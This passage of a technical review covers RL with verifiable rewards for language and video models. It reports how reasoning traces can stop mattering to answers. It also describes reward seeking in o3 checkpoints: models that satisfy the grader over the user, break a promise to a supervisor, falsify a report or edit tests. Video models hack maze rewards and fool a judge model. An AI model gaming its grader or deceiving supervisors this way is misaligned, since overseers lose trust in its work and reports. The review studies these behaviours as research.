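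They then trained the same model to answer immediately, without a reasoning trace. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, this version was about 5 points more accurate on average. On the remaining tasks, the version that wrote out its reasoning was 18 points more accurate. The model could evidently solve some of the puzzles without written reasoning, and on those the trace no longer helped.

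GRPO helps explain this, because it scores the trace only by its answer. If the answer doesn't depend on the trace, clear and vague traces earn the reward equally often, so the reward does nothing to keep the trace clear.

### Good examples and an added reward

Yu and colleagues ran SFT before RLVR on eight of the tasks where both measures were close to zero. They used traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, which they had asked to explain each solution as if teaching a student. The SFT loss covered only the trace, not the final answer. The table shows approximate values at the end of RLVR.

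| SFT examples | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without SFT and finished between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples.

One task is to transform a grid of numbers. For example, reversing each row of a grid with rows 8 5 5 and 7 6 4 gives 5 5 8 and 4 6 7. Keeping the last two columns then leaves 5 8 and 6 7. After RLVR alone, the model tended to name the operations in its traces for this task without carrying them out. After SFT and then RLVR, it listed the grid at each stage.

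SFT helped because RLVR can only reinforce traces that the model already writes. Across the 40 tasks, values before training correlated with values afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. Once a model writes out its intermediate results and uses them, a mistake in the trace usually leads to a wrong answer, so the reward starts to favour accurate traces. CIR and SR kept rising during RLVR.

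Here, whether the trace listed each intermediate grid, arguably a matter of format, determined whether it contributed anything to the answer. SFT therefore did more than make the output readable for the verifier.

Yu and colleagues got a similar improvement without a teacher by adding SR to the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\text{SR}$$

If all four rollouts in a group are correct, the ordinary reward gives each an advantage of zero. If two of them also have sufficient traces, the new rewards with α = 1 are 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then favors the sufficient traces over the others, even though all four lead to the same answer. Adding CIR to the reward instead also worked, and rewarding either measure generally improved the other.

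With α = 1, a clear trace with a wrong answer gets the same reward as a vague trace with a right one, yet accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. A model could also raise its SR by copying the question into the trace. To test for this, Yu and colleagues deleted any paraphrase of the question before scoring, and SR still improved. The added reward didn't reliably raise accuracy on tasks the model almost never solved, because it contains no information about how to solve them. Examples from a teacher are more useful for those tasks.

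These models all had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and many of the tasks were short puzzles. When a problem is too long to solve without written steps, the answer must depend on the trace. The results therefore don't indicate how often a large model's written reasoning on hard problems has no effect on its answer.

A trace that matters to the answer may still be hard for people to read. Some reasoning models drift into strange and seemingly nonsensical language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proves that RLVR, unlike SFT, puts no limit on this drift. In the paper's experiments, drift arose on new kinds of reasoning task, where the base model lacked the behaviour that training was meant to produce. Koller also proves that limiting the drift limits the expected reward. This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' results, because a limit could reduce the reward only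 slightly on puzzles that ordinary language describes well.

### Acting on beliefs about the grader

In one test, a user asked for an odd number, but a block of metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones. A checkpoint from late in the training of OpenAI's o3 noticed the conflict and decided to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often models choose the grader over the user.

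They call this behaviour reward seeking and define it by how much a model's actions depend on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It differs from reward hacking. A model that hacks rewards might learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" out of habit and keep doing so after learning that the grader had started to penalise it, whereas a reward-seeking model would stop.

Reward seeking is hard to observe, because a model that optimises for the grader's approval and one that optimises for doing the task behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about what the grader and users prefer. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which stated that OpenAI's grader rewards one coding style and that users prefer another. They fine-tuned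 a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never described a model acting on these preferences, so the models had no examples of that behaviour to imitate.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader prefers } f,\ \text{users prefer } \neg f) - R(\text{grader prefers } \neg f,\ \text{users prefer } f)$$

R is the share of outputs with the style f, and ¬f is the opposite style. OpenAI calls the result the grader gap. If the first copy uses f in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents had to mention both the grader and users, because a model given only the grader's preference may reasonably infer that users share it.

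The team applied this method to four checkpoints from one o3 training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap grew during the run whenever the grader was one of the two parties. It changed comparatively little when the documents described conflicts among users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. This suggests that the models became more responsive to the grader specifically, rather than to authority in general.

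Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

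The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents' main effect was to make it honest when it believed honesty earned reward. This is still worrying, because the honesty could disappear if the model stopped believing that anyone was grading it. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

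Results from the two models that had learned to edit test files link weak tests to reward seeking. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The invented documents didn't mention editing tests, so the training had apparently taught the models something broader than that behaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports another kind of generalisation in open models such as Olmo-7b, which misbehaved in other settings as they learned to hack the reward.

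### How common reward seeking is

The evidence that reward seeking grows during RLVR comes mainly from a single o3 run. In that run, the growth was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. Most of the tasks were short, and the method needed a lot of adjustment before it gave reliable results. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the finding by comparing Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and didn't find the effect. Either Olmo's training didn't produce reward seeking or the documents failed to change the model's behaviour. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous in this way.

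Measured rates of reward seeking depend heavily on the setting. On tests designed to bring it out, the o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%. Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Such awareness also doesn't establish that the model put the grader's criteria above the user's wishes.

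### Why varied training could favour reward seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for explaining why a trait becomes more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework expresses the training pressures behind these changes as measurable quantities, and the team tested it on several training pipelines and models.

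Rejection sampling gives a simple example of such a pressure. Suppose a trait appears in a share q of rollouts. After one round of fine-tuning on the successful rollouts, if the model copies them perfectly, the share changes by

$$\Delta q = \frac{q(1-q)\,(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}})}{\bar r}$$

where r̄ is the overall success rate, and the other two terms are the success rates with and without the trait. If these are 90% and 60%, a trait found in 1% of rollouts rises to 1.5%, while one found in half of them rises to 60%. The trait needn't cause the success. It only has to occur more often in successful rollouts.

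*Physics of RL*, an earlier blog post, hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward seeking more likely to emerge. For example, suppose each of 20 updates doubles the weight of every strategy that succeeds, and a trick that works in only one environment starts out 1,000 times as common as reward seeking, which works in all of them. If all 20 updates take place in one environment, both strategies double 20 times and the trick keeps its lead. If the updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick doubles only twice. Reward seeking still doubles 20 times and ends up about 260 times as common as any one trick in its own environment. This works only if what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

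The toy model in *Physics of RL* showed a similar effect. The rarer reward seeking was at the start, the more variety it needed to dominate. The boundary between where it dominated and where it didn't was close to a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, so the variety needed grew roughly as a power of the initial rarity.

Trying to do the task as intended also works in every environment, so varied training alone doesn't favor reward seeking, but errors in the checks could. Suppose that doing the intended task passes the check 60% of the time in every environment. Reward seeking does equally well in 95% of environments but always passes in the other 5%, where the check is faulty, so its overall pass rate is 62%. With rejection sampling, it would grow from 1% of rollouts to half in about 140 rounds if nothing else changed. A small share of faulty checks can therefore matter in a long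 training run, and adding more environments won't help if some of the new ones have faulty checks too.

### Habits from supervised fine-tuning

Because of the factor q(1 − q), a rare trait spreads slowly even if it earns more reward, so the strategies that SFT makes common start with an advantage. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes this as the rich getting richer, and argues that the strategies a model tries first can affect which solution it learns. This effect helped Yu and colleagues' clear traces spread, but it can also help bad habits spread.

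SFT makes every token of an example more probable, including any remark about the grader's preferences, and it can produce reward seeking without reinforcement learning. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on examples in which it acted on the grader's preferences and described this in its reasoning as its own goal. When they set the grader's preferences against those of users, the resulting model showed a gap of 81 points.

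Keeping only examples with correct answers doesn't solve the problem. If the filter uses the same verifier as RLVR, it will accept the same cheating programs and lucky guesses. Even a trace with a good solution can contain speculation about the test.

Olmo 3's developers released checkpoints from every training stage, which lets researchers trace how such habits change. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often the model wrote that it might be in a test. The rate was about 1% during pretraining, rose substantially with SFT, fell sharply with direct preference optimisation and rose again with RLVR. In one pair of released models, about three more weeks of RLVR roughly doubled the rate. The drop after preference optimisation may mean only that the model stopped mentioning the possibility.

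Training against bad behaviour has a similar weakness. A reward-seeking model may learn that a particular act now loses reward, yet still seek reward as much as before. As preliminary support, Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training meant to stop models from scheming generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

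## How reinforcement learning works in image and video generators

RLVR raises or lowers the probabilities that a language model assigns to tokens, but most current image and video generators don't assign such probabilities. They start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps, which are usually deterministic. In 2025, researchers adapted GRPO to these generators by making each step partly random, so that its possible results have probabilities that training can adjust.

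### From noise to video

A video contains too many pixels to process directly, so a separate network first compresses it into a smaller array of numbers, the latent. *Wan* (2025), Alibaba's technical report on its open video models, describes a network that shrinks a video by a factor of 4 in time and 8 in height and width. It reduces an 81-frame clip at 1280 × 720 pixels from about 224 million numbers to 4.8 million. The generator works on the latent, and a decoder turns the result back into frames.

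Wan's generator learns by flow matching, a method from Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*. Let x₀ be the latent of a training video and x₁ an array of the same size filled with random numbers from a normal distribution. Their mixture at noise level t, between 0 and 1, is

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

As t rises, the mixture moves in a straight line from the video to the noise, with constant velocity x₁ − x₀. (Some papers, including *Wan*, count t in the opposite direction.) The network v_θ receives the mixture, the noise level and the prompt c, and learns to predict the velocity by minimising

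$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - (x_1 - x_0)\|^2\,\big]$$

To generate a video, a sampler draws pure noise and follows the predicted velocity backwards in steps of size Δ:

$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta\, v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$$

Suppose the latent is a single number, with a training value of 2 and a noise value of −1. Halfway between them, at t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.5 and the velocity is −3. A step from t = 0.5 to t = 0.4 takes the latent to 0.8, the same value as the mixture at t = 0.4.

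With real data, many pairs of video and noise could have produced the same mixture, so the network minimizes its squared error by predicting the average velocity over all of them. Lipman and colleagues proved that following these averages turns the distribution of noise into the distribution of training videos. The averages change along the way, so the path bends and the sampler needs many steps to follow it.

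Pretraining and SFT both minimise this loss, on different data. Wan's developers assembled billions of images and videos for pretraining, starting with small images and then adding five-second clips at increasing resolution. For SFT, they continued training the pretrained model, with the same architecture and optimiser settings, on millions of items selected for visual quality and motion. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced VideoRLVR in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*. They fine-tuned a 5-billion-parameter Wan model with the flow-matching loss on 30,000 videos of solved puzzles, a third of them mazes.

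Like the SFT loss for text, this loss does not measure whether a solution is correct. A path that cuts through a maze wall may differ from a valid one in only a small part of the picture.

### The missing probabilities

A policy gradient needs the probability of each output, but in the sampling equation above, each latent fully determines the next. After even a tiny change to the weights, the same step produces a slightly different latent, and the one in the old rollout now has zero probability, which makes GRPO's ratio of new to old probabilities useless.

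*Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) notes that the starting noise is the only source of randomness. Different starting noise produces different videos, which a verifier could rank. But the noise doesn't depend on the model's weights, so the model makes no random choices that training could make more likely.

In principle, the finished video has a probability density. Calculating it means tracking how the velocity field stretches and squeezes the space around the whole path, which takes a lot of computation for an array with millions of entries. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers several methods that avoid this calculation. Some pass the reward's gradient back through the sampling process, but a program that checks a maze usually has no gradient. Others replace the probability ratio with a comparison of flow-matching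 losses, or weight ordinary regression by reward.

### Adding noise at each step

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, kept the policy gradient and changed the sampler. At each step, it adds fresh noise and removes a little more of the old noise to make room. The predicted velocity already implies an estimate of the old noise:

$$\hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$$

The new step is

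$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta\, v_\theta \;-\; \frac{\sigma_t^2\,\Delta}{2t}\,\hat{x}_1 \;+\; \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\,z$$

Here z is an array of new random numbers from a normal distribution, and σ_t controls how much noise the step adds. Setting σ_t to zero gives the ordinary step.

The amount of old noise to remove follows from how random noise spreads a distribution. Let p_t be the distribution of latents at noise level t. Adding noise carries probability away from crowded regions, much as ink spreads in water, and its effect on p_t is the same as if each latent drifted at a rate of −½σ_t²∇log p_t. An equal drift in the opposite direction cancels the spreading. For the straight-line mixtures used here,

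$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t) = -\frac{\hat{x}_1}{t}$$

when the model's prediction is accurate. Over a step of size Δ, the cancelling drift is therefore −σ_t²Δx̂₁/(2t), which is exactly the term that removes old noise. Individual videos now take random paths, but at every noise level the distribution of latents stays the same as under the deterministic sampler.

Given the current latent, the next one now has a normal distribution. Its mean μ_θ is everything in the new step except the fresh noise, and its standard deviation is σ_t√Δ. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of the step is

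$$\log \pi_\theta(x_{t-\Delta}\mid x_t,c) = -\frac{\|x_{t-\Delta}-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta}$$

Training can therefore make a step more probable by moving the mean towards the latent that the step actually produced.

The distributions match exactly only when the steps are infinitely small. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, show that larger steps leave too much noise. With Flow-GRPO's noise setting and ten equal steps, a step from t = 0.5 should end at a noise level of 0.4 but ends at about 0.415, an excess of 3.7%. With 40 steps, the excess for the corresponding step is 0.2%. Their sampler combines old and fresh noise in proportions that give the right level for any step size. It led to higher final rewards when the reward came from a model of aesthetics or human preference. With a reward based on detecting objects,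 training was faster but ended at a similar reward, perhaps because a detector can still find an object in a slightly grainy image.

Xue, Wu and colleagues developed the same remedy in parallel in *DanceGRPO* (2025) and applied it to image and video generators, mostly with learned rewards for appearance and motion. Training raised the motion score of the video model HunyuanVideo from 1.37 to 3.85, but this score came from the same reward model used in training. Human artists also preferred the trained models' outputs.

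DanceGRPO gives every rollout in a group the same starting noise, because different starting noise led to reward hacking and unstable training in video generation. All the variation within a group therefore comes from the noise added during sampling. A deterministic sampler would make every video in the group identical.

### One update on a maze

In VideoRLVR, the model receives a picture of a maze and an instruction to solve it, and generates 16 videos in 20 denoising steps each. The decoder turns the final latents into frames, and a verifier checks the path in each video. VideoRLVR gives partial credit, but suppose for simplicity that the reward is 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise, and that four videos succeed. GRPO's usual formula gives each of those four an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other 12 an advantage of −0.58.

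The update then computes GRPO's probability ratio ρ for every trained step of every video:

$$\log\rho = \frac{\|x_{t-\Delta}-\mu_{\text{old}}\|^2-\|x_{t-\Delta}-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta\,D}$$

VideoRLVR divides by D, the number of entries in the latent, because small shifts in millions of entries would otherwise add up to an enormous ratio. The ratio then goes into the same clipped objective used for text.

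Suppose random noise raised the value of a single entry (D = 1) by one standard deviation. If training then raises the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation, the ratio becomes 1.10. In a successful video, this counts as an improvement until the ratio reaches the clip at 1.2, when the mean has risen by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Training lowers the mean if the video failed. One random change is very weak evidence about what helped, but over many groups, the changes that lead to valid paths appear more often in successful videos, while the effects of the others tend to cancel out.

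The KL penalty, which limits drift from the SFT checkpoint, also becomes easy to compute. For two normal distributions with the same spread, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta}$$

The penalty is a weighted squared difference between the two models' predicted velocities. VideoRLVR averages it over the latent's entries as well, and sets its weight β to 0.04. When Zhu and colleagues removed the penalty, they saw reward hacking early in training. In their example, the model filled in all the corridors of the maze. This connected the start to the goal without touching a wall, so the video received the maximum reward.

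### Each decision changes the whole video

A language model adds one token at a time without changing the earlier ones. A denoising step changes the latent for every frame at once, and the last frame of a maze video exists in rough form from the first step. Reinforcement learning therefore trains decisions about how to denoise the whole video, not successive moves through the maze. Zhu and colleagues state that their decision process runs over denoising steps and not reasoning steps, although they also compare a video's frames to the intermediate steps a language model writes. A verifier may read the frames in order, but the policy gradient does not use that order.

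*Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the reward arrives only after the last denoising step and that GRPO applies the same advantage to every step. If a path in a video crosses a wall in one frame, every frame at every trained step gets the same negative advantage. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes severe difficulty in working out which steps deserve the credit.

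Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, argue that a video model's solution to a problem develops across denoising steps instead of across frames. At each step, they decoded the model's current estimate of the finished video, x_t − t·v_θ. Early estimates of a maze video showed several routes at once, and later ones showed only the final route. They found similar competing possibilities in 72% of the 200 examples they inspected.

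These images are weaker evidence of a search than they seem. A network trained on squared error predicts an average, so if a video could still follow either of two routes, the network's best estimate will contain faint traces of both. Wang and colleagues reply that the candidates are too coherent to be ordinary blur and appear much more often in a model fine-tuned on reasoning tasks than in general video generators. But an average of two sensible routes would also look coherent.

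They also replaced parts of the latent with noise during generation. Replacing every frame at a single step lowered a benchmark score from 0.685 to below 0.3, while replacing one frame at every step lowered it much less. The comparison is uneven, because the model can use neighbouring frames to repair the video when only one is replaced. Still, if the model worked through the maze frame by frame, losing a frame should have disrupted its reasoning.

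### Cheaper training

Generating a group of videos takes a lot of compute, and computing gradients through every denoising step takes more. Flow-GRPO uses fewer steps during training and returns to the full number afterwards. Its image model normally takes 40 steps, but training with 10 was more than four times as fast and reached the same final reward. Training with 5 didn't reliably save more time and sometimes slowed learning.

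The ten-step images had visible colour shifts and blurred details. This did little harm because GRPO only compares images within a group, and a blurred picture can still show the right number of objects. *Wan-R1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a smaller reduction for video, with 30 steps in training and 50 in evaluation.

VideoRLVR generates each video in 20 steps but trains only the first 10. It applies added noise and gradient updates to those steps and runs the remaining 10 deterministically. Zhu and colleagues used mazes to compare this with training all 20 steps.

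| Denoising steps trained | Time per training step | Maze success |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 156 seconds | 72.3% |
| First 10 | 93.5 seconds | 72.2% |

The test set had 1,000 mazes, so the difference in success is one maze. Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to early steps determining the layout and later steps refining the appearance.

DanceGRPO's experiments suggest that this shortcut has limits. Training an image generator on only the first 30% of steps gave worse results than training on all of them, although those early steps contributed more than their share. Xue and colleagues skipped a random 40% of steps instead. Their reward measured how attractive the images were, which depends on fine detail much more than the validity of a maze path does. The 30% cut-off was also earlier than VideoRLVR's, and Wang and colleagues found that the outcome is settled mainly in the middle steps.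 A maze model trained on only the first 30% might therefore do worse too.

MixGRPO adds noise at some steps and runs the others deterministically. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026) reports that its reward on video tends to collapse when the share of noisy steps is small.

### Object counts and text on signs

Flow-GRPO's image experiments were an early test of the method with rewards that a program can check. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, on prompts such as "a photo of four giraffes". An object detector counted the giraffes, and the reward was

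$$r = 1-\frac{|N_{\text{drawn}}-N_{\text{requested}}|}{N_{\text{requested}}}$$

An image with three giraffes therefore earned 0.75. When a prompt specified colours or positions, the model earned part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest for the right colour or position.

In a separate run, the prompts specified words to appear on a sign. A text-recognition program read the sign, and the reward decreased with each single-character edit needed to correct the text. If the sign should say BAKERY but says BAKRY, it needs one edit for a six-letter word, so the reward is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

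| Test | Before | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, average of six tasks | 63% | 95% |
| Number of objects | 50% | 95% |
| Relative position | 24% | 99% |
| Right colour on each object | 52% | 86% |
| Five or six objects, after training on two to four | 13% | 48% |
| Text on signs | 59% | 92% |

The figures for signs are average rewards, so 92% doesn't mean that 92% of the signs were perfect.

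The starting model already drew the right number of objects about half the time, which gave GRPO plenty of successes to reinforce. The model evidently learned more than its training prompts, since it improved on numbers it had never trained on. Its average score on 20 kinds of object absent from training rose from 64% to 90%.

However, GenEval's detector supplied both the reward and the test score, so some of the gain could come from drawing objects in a way that suits the detector. Results on a separate benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, suggest a smaller improvement in counting, with the score for numbers rising from 0.59 to 0.68, though the two benchmarks use different scales and prompts. On T2I-CompBench++, the score for positions in the picture rose from 0.29 to 0.54, while the score for textures fell by about 0.01.

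The KL penalty largely preserved image quality and had almost no effect on these task scores. The model reached 95% on GenEval with or without it. On a separate set of prompts, an automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, but only to 4.01 with it. Training took longer with the penalty.

When Liu and colleagues used a learned model of human preference as the reward, image quality did not drop without the penalty, but the outputs converged on a single style. This may explain why Xue and colleagues saw little difference when they left the penalty out of DanceGRPO, since most of their rewards measured visual quality. In their experiments, training on a preference score alone tended to produce an unnatural, "oily" look, and adding a reward for matching the prompt made the images more natural.

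Liu and colleagues also compared Flow-GRPO with SFT on the highest-scoring image in each group, the image equivalent of rejection sampling. Flow-GRPO did much better, even when they updated the model that supplied the SFT images every 40 steps. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments on language models, rejection sampling came within a few points of GRPO. The gap may be wider here partly because the SFT version learned from only one image in each group of 24, ignoring other good images as well as the failures.

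## Do the three stages carry over to video reasoning?

Zhu and colleagues applied the common account to video generators almost unchanged. They and several later teams have tested parts of it on mazes and other puzzles, where the model has to generate a video of the solution from a picture of the unsolved puzzle.

### Three puzzles and their verifiers

Zhu and colleagues used three kinds of puzzle, with 10,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples of each. In Maze, the video draws a path between opposite corners of a grid without crossing a wall. In FlowFree, it joins pairs of coloured dots with paths that don't cross and that together fill the board. In Sokoban, a figure pushes up to three boxes onto marked squares. The figure can't pull, so a box that ends up in a corner stays there.

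A program built each puzzle together with a solution and rendered the solution as an 81-frame video for SFT. It also stored the layout, which the verifier needs to check the model's videos. In FlowFree, the verifier reads the colours of the finished board and checks that the original dots are still there, that each pair is connected and that the board is full. In Sokoban, it has to check every frame, because a video could end with all the boxes on their targets even if one of them slid through a wall.

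### Success after SFT and after RLVR

Zhu and colleagues trained a model with SFT for five passes over 30,000 puzzles, then with RLVR for one pass over the same puzzles. For comparison, they also continued SFT to ten passes.

| Training | Maze | FlowFree | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Wan2.2-TI2V-5B) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SFT, 5 passes | 66.1% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| SFT, 10 passes | 69.0% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
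| SFT, 5 passes, then RLVR | 72.2% | 7.9% | 6.1% |

On mazes, most of the success came with SFT. RLVR's lead over ten passes of SFT is 3.2 points, or 32 mazes. If the test results are independent, the standard error of this lead is about 2.0 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time. The leads on the harder puzzles are clearer, at 5.5 standard errors for FlowFree and 3.7 for Sokoban. These standard errors account only for the choice of test puzzles, and a second training run could have turned out differently. RLVR also generated 16 videos for every puzzle, so the comparison with longer SFT isn't matched for compute.

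Even after RLVR, the model failed on more than 90% of the FlowFree and Sokoban puzzles. F1 measures how closely a drawing matches the reference solution by combining precision (the share of what the model drew that matches the solution) and recall (the share of the solution that it drew). On FlowFree, F1 rose only from 42.8 after ten passes of SFT to 44.0 after RLVR, while the number of fully correct boards tripled. RLVR may therefore have mostly helped the model complete boards that were already nearly right.

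The F1 of 29.4 reported for VideoRLVR on Sokoban must be a mistake. A precision of 34.0 and a recall of 12.5 give an F1 of 18.3, and averaging F1 over individual videos could only lower it. The success rates don't depend on this number.

Without the KL penalty, the model hacked the reward by filling in every corridor of a maze. The finished model's precision rose from 80.2 to 82.1, which helps rule out this behavior because filling in every corridor would have lowered precision.

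The same results include a model called Wan-R1, which solved 31.9% of the mazes. The citation for this model leads to VR-Bench, a benchmark of maze videos whose developers trained the model with SFT alone. Liu and colleagues' paper *Wan-R1* calls this model Wan-SFT and uses it as the starting point for a different model, trained with reinforcement learning. VideoRLVR's results therefore don't compare its reinforcement learning method with the one in *Wan-R1*.

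Zhu and colleagues also report transfer to unfamiliar tasks. They used VBVR-Bench, which comes from *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) and covers 100 visual reasoning tasks, half of them absent from the suite's training data. On that half, VideoRLVR scored 60.2, compared with 26.2 for CogVideoX1.5, a different model that the paper calls the 5B baseline. Without a score for the SFT checkpoint, we can't tell how much of the 60.2 came from RLVR.

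### Binary rewards and partial credit

A sparse reward marks only full success, while a dense reward also gives credit for partial success. VideoRLVR normally uses dense rewards. For Maze, it multiplies a score for connecting the start to the goal by a score for respecting the walls. For Sokoban, half of the reward depends on where the boxes end up and half on the share of legal moves. The FlowFree reward has four parts:

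$$r = 0.15\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.35\,r_{\text{dots}} + 0.30\,r_{\text{connected}} + 0.20\,r_{\text{filled}}$$

The four parts of the reward measure valid paths between dots, preservation of the original dots, connected regions of colour, and how much of the board the paths fill. Suppose one failed video scores 0.8, 1, 0.8 and 0.9 on these parts and another scores 0.4, 1, 0.6 and 0.7. Their rewards are 0.89 and 0.73, so GRPO favours the first, whereas a sparse reward would give both zero.

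When Zhu and colleagues switched to a sparse reward, maze success still rose from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 steps, slightly above the 72.2% reached with the dense reward. On FlowFree, success stayed between 2.3% and 2.6%.

They attribute the failure on FlowFree to the lack of successes within groups. This explanation holds only if the successes were concentrated on a few easy puzzles. If the model had a 2.4% chance of solving every puzzle, 32% of groups of 16 would contain a success, which would probably be enough for some learning. But if it solved 5% of the puzzles 48% of the time and never solved the rest, its average success rate would still be 2.4%, and at most 5% of groups would contain a success.

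Results from Liu and colleagues also suggest that sparse rewards work when success is already fairly common. On VR-Bench's regular mazes, their starting model drew the exact reference route in 33.3% of videos. Training with a sparse reward for an exact match raised this to 58.3%, and adding credit for partial progress raised it to 61.1%. The paper describes the improvement from the sparse reward as limited, but in its reported results that reward accounted for most of the gain.

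A vision-language model, which takes images or video as well as text, could in principle replace the verifier. When Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct as the judge, exact matches dropped to 11.1%, a third of the starting model's rate. The trained model had learned to show the agent moving smoothly and confidently along wrong paths, which the judge rewarded. In one example, the judge gave the maximum score to a video with visible glitches and described it as glitch-free.

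*VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that such judges are also inconsistent. When the judges scored the same videos twice at temperature 0, which should remove deliberate randomness, they changed 55% to 93% of their scores. A rule-based scorer always gave the same score, but it agreed with just over 60% of individual human preferences between videos, compared with 54% for GPT-5.5 and about 77% for people with one another.

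### Exact routes and unfamiliar mazes

VR-Bench has regular grid mazes, irregular mazes with curved paths, 3D mazes, a game called Trapfield in which the agent avoids traps, and Sokoban. The verifier tracks the agent and compares its path with the shortest route. For an exact match in the table below, every step must match the shortest route. The last two columns count every video in which the agent reaches the goal.

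| Puzzle | Exact match, SFT | Exact match, RLVR | Goal reached, SFT | Goal reached, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular maze | 33.3% | 61.1% | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| Irregular maze | 56.9% | 47.9% | 69.4% | 69.7% |
| Trapfield | 38.9% | 90.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 3D maze | 65.3% | 94.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Sokoban | 4.2% | 30.6% | 69.4% | 68.1% |

Exact matches became far more common on four of the five puzzles. The scores imply about 72 tests per puzzle, so these four gains are too large to be chance, but the fall on irregular mazes is only about 1.1 standard errors and could be chance. The baseline is the checkpoint that RLVR started from, so longer SFT might have closed part of the gap.

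RLVR hardly changed how often the agent reached the goal. It improved the route, which is what the reward mostly measured. Half of the reward depended on consecutive correct steps, 30% on an exact match and 20% on keeping the maze unchanged. Since a detour can also be a valid solution, the rise in exact matches may overstate the rise in solved puzzles. But an agent can also reach the goal by cutting through a wall, so some of the videos that RLVR improved may have been invalid before.

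On Sokoban, the routes improved, but the share of the background that stayed unchanged fell from 94.1% to 73.0%. Liu and colleagues had included this share in the reward because a model can otherwise get a good path by removing walls. With their weights, the fall lowered the average reward by about 0.04, while the better routes raised it by about 0.09. The net effect was a higher reward, and a larger weight on the background might have prevented the fall.

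The same team tested whether training only on easy puzzles carried over to hard ones. With RLVR, the model matched the reference route on 91.7% of hard 3D mazes, compared with 4.2% for SFT. On hard irregular mazes, SFT did better, with 54.2% compared with 20.8% for RLVR. The paper's text reports 68.4% precision for the RLVR model on these mazes, but its table lists that score for the SFT model and 51.6% for the RLVR model.

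They also changed the textures of the mazes. The table gives exact matches on two textures that the models had not seen in training.

| Puzzle | SFT, first texture | SFT, second texture | RLVR, first texture | RLVR, second texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular maze | 1.4% | 23.6% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Irregular maze | 22.2% | 15.3% | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| Trapfield | 9.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
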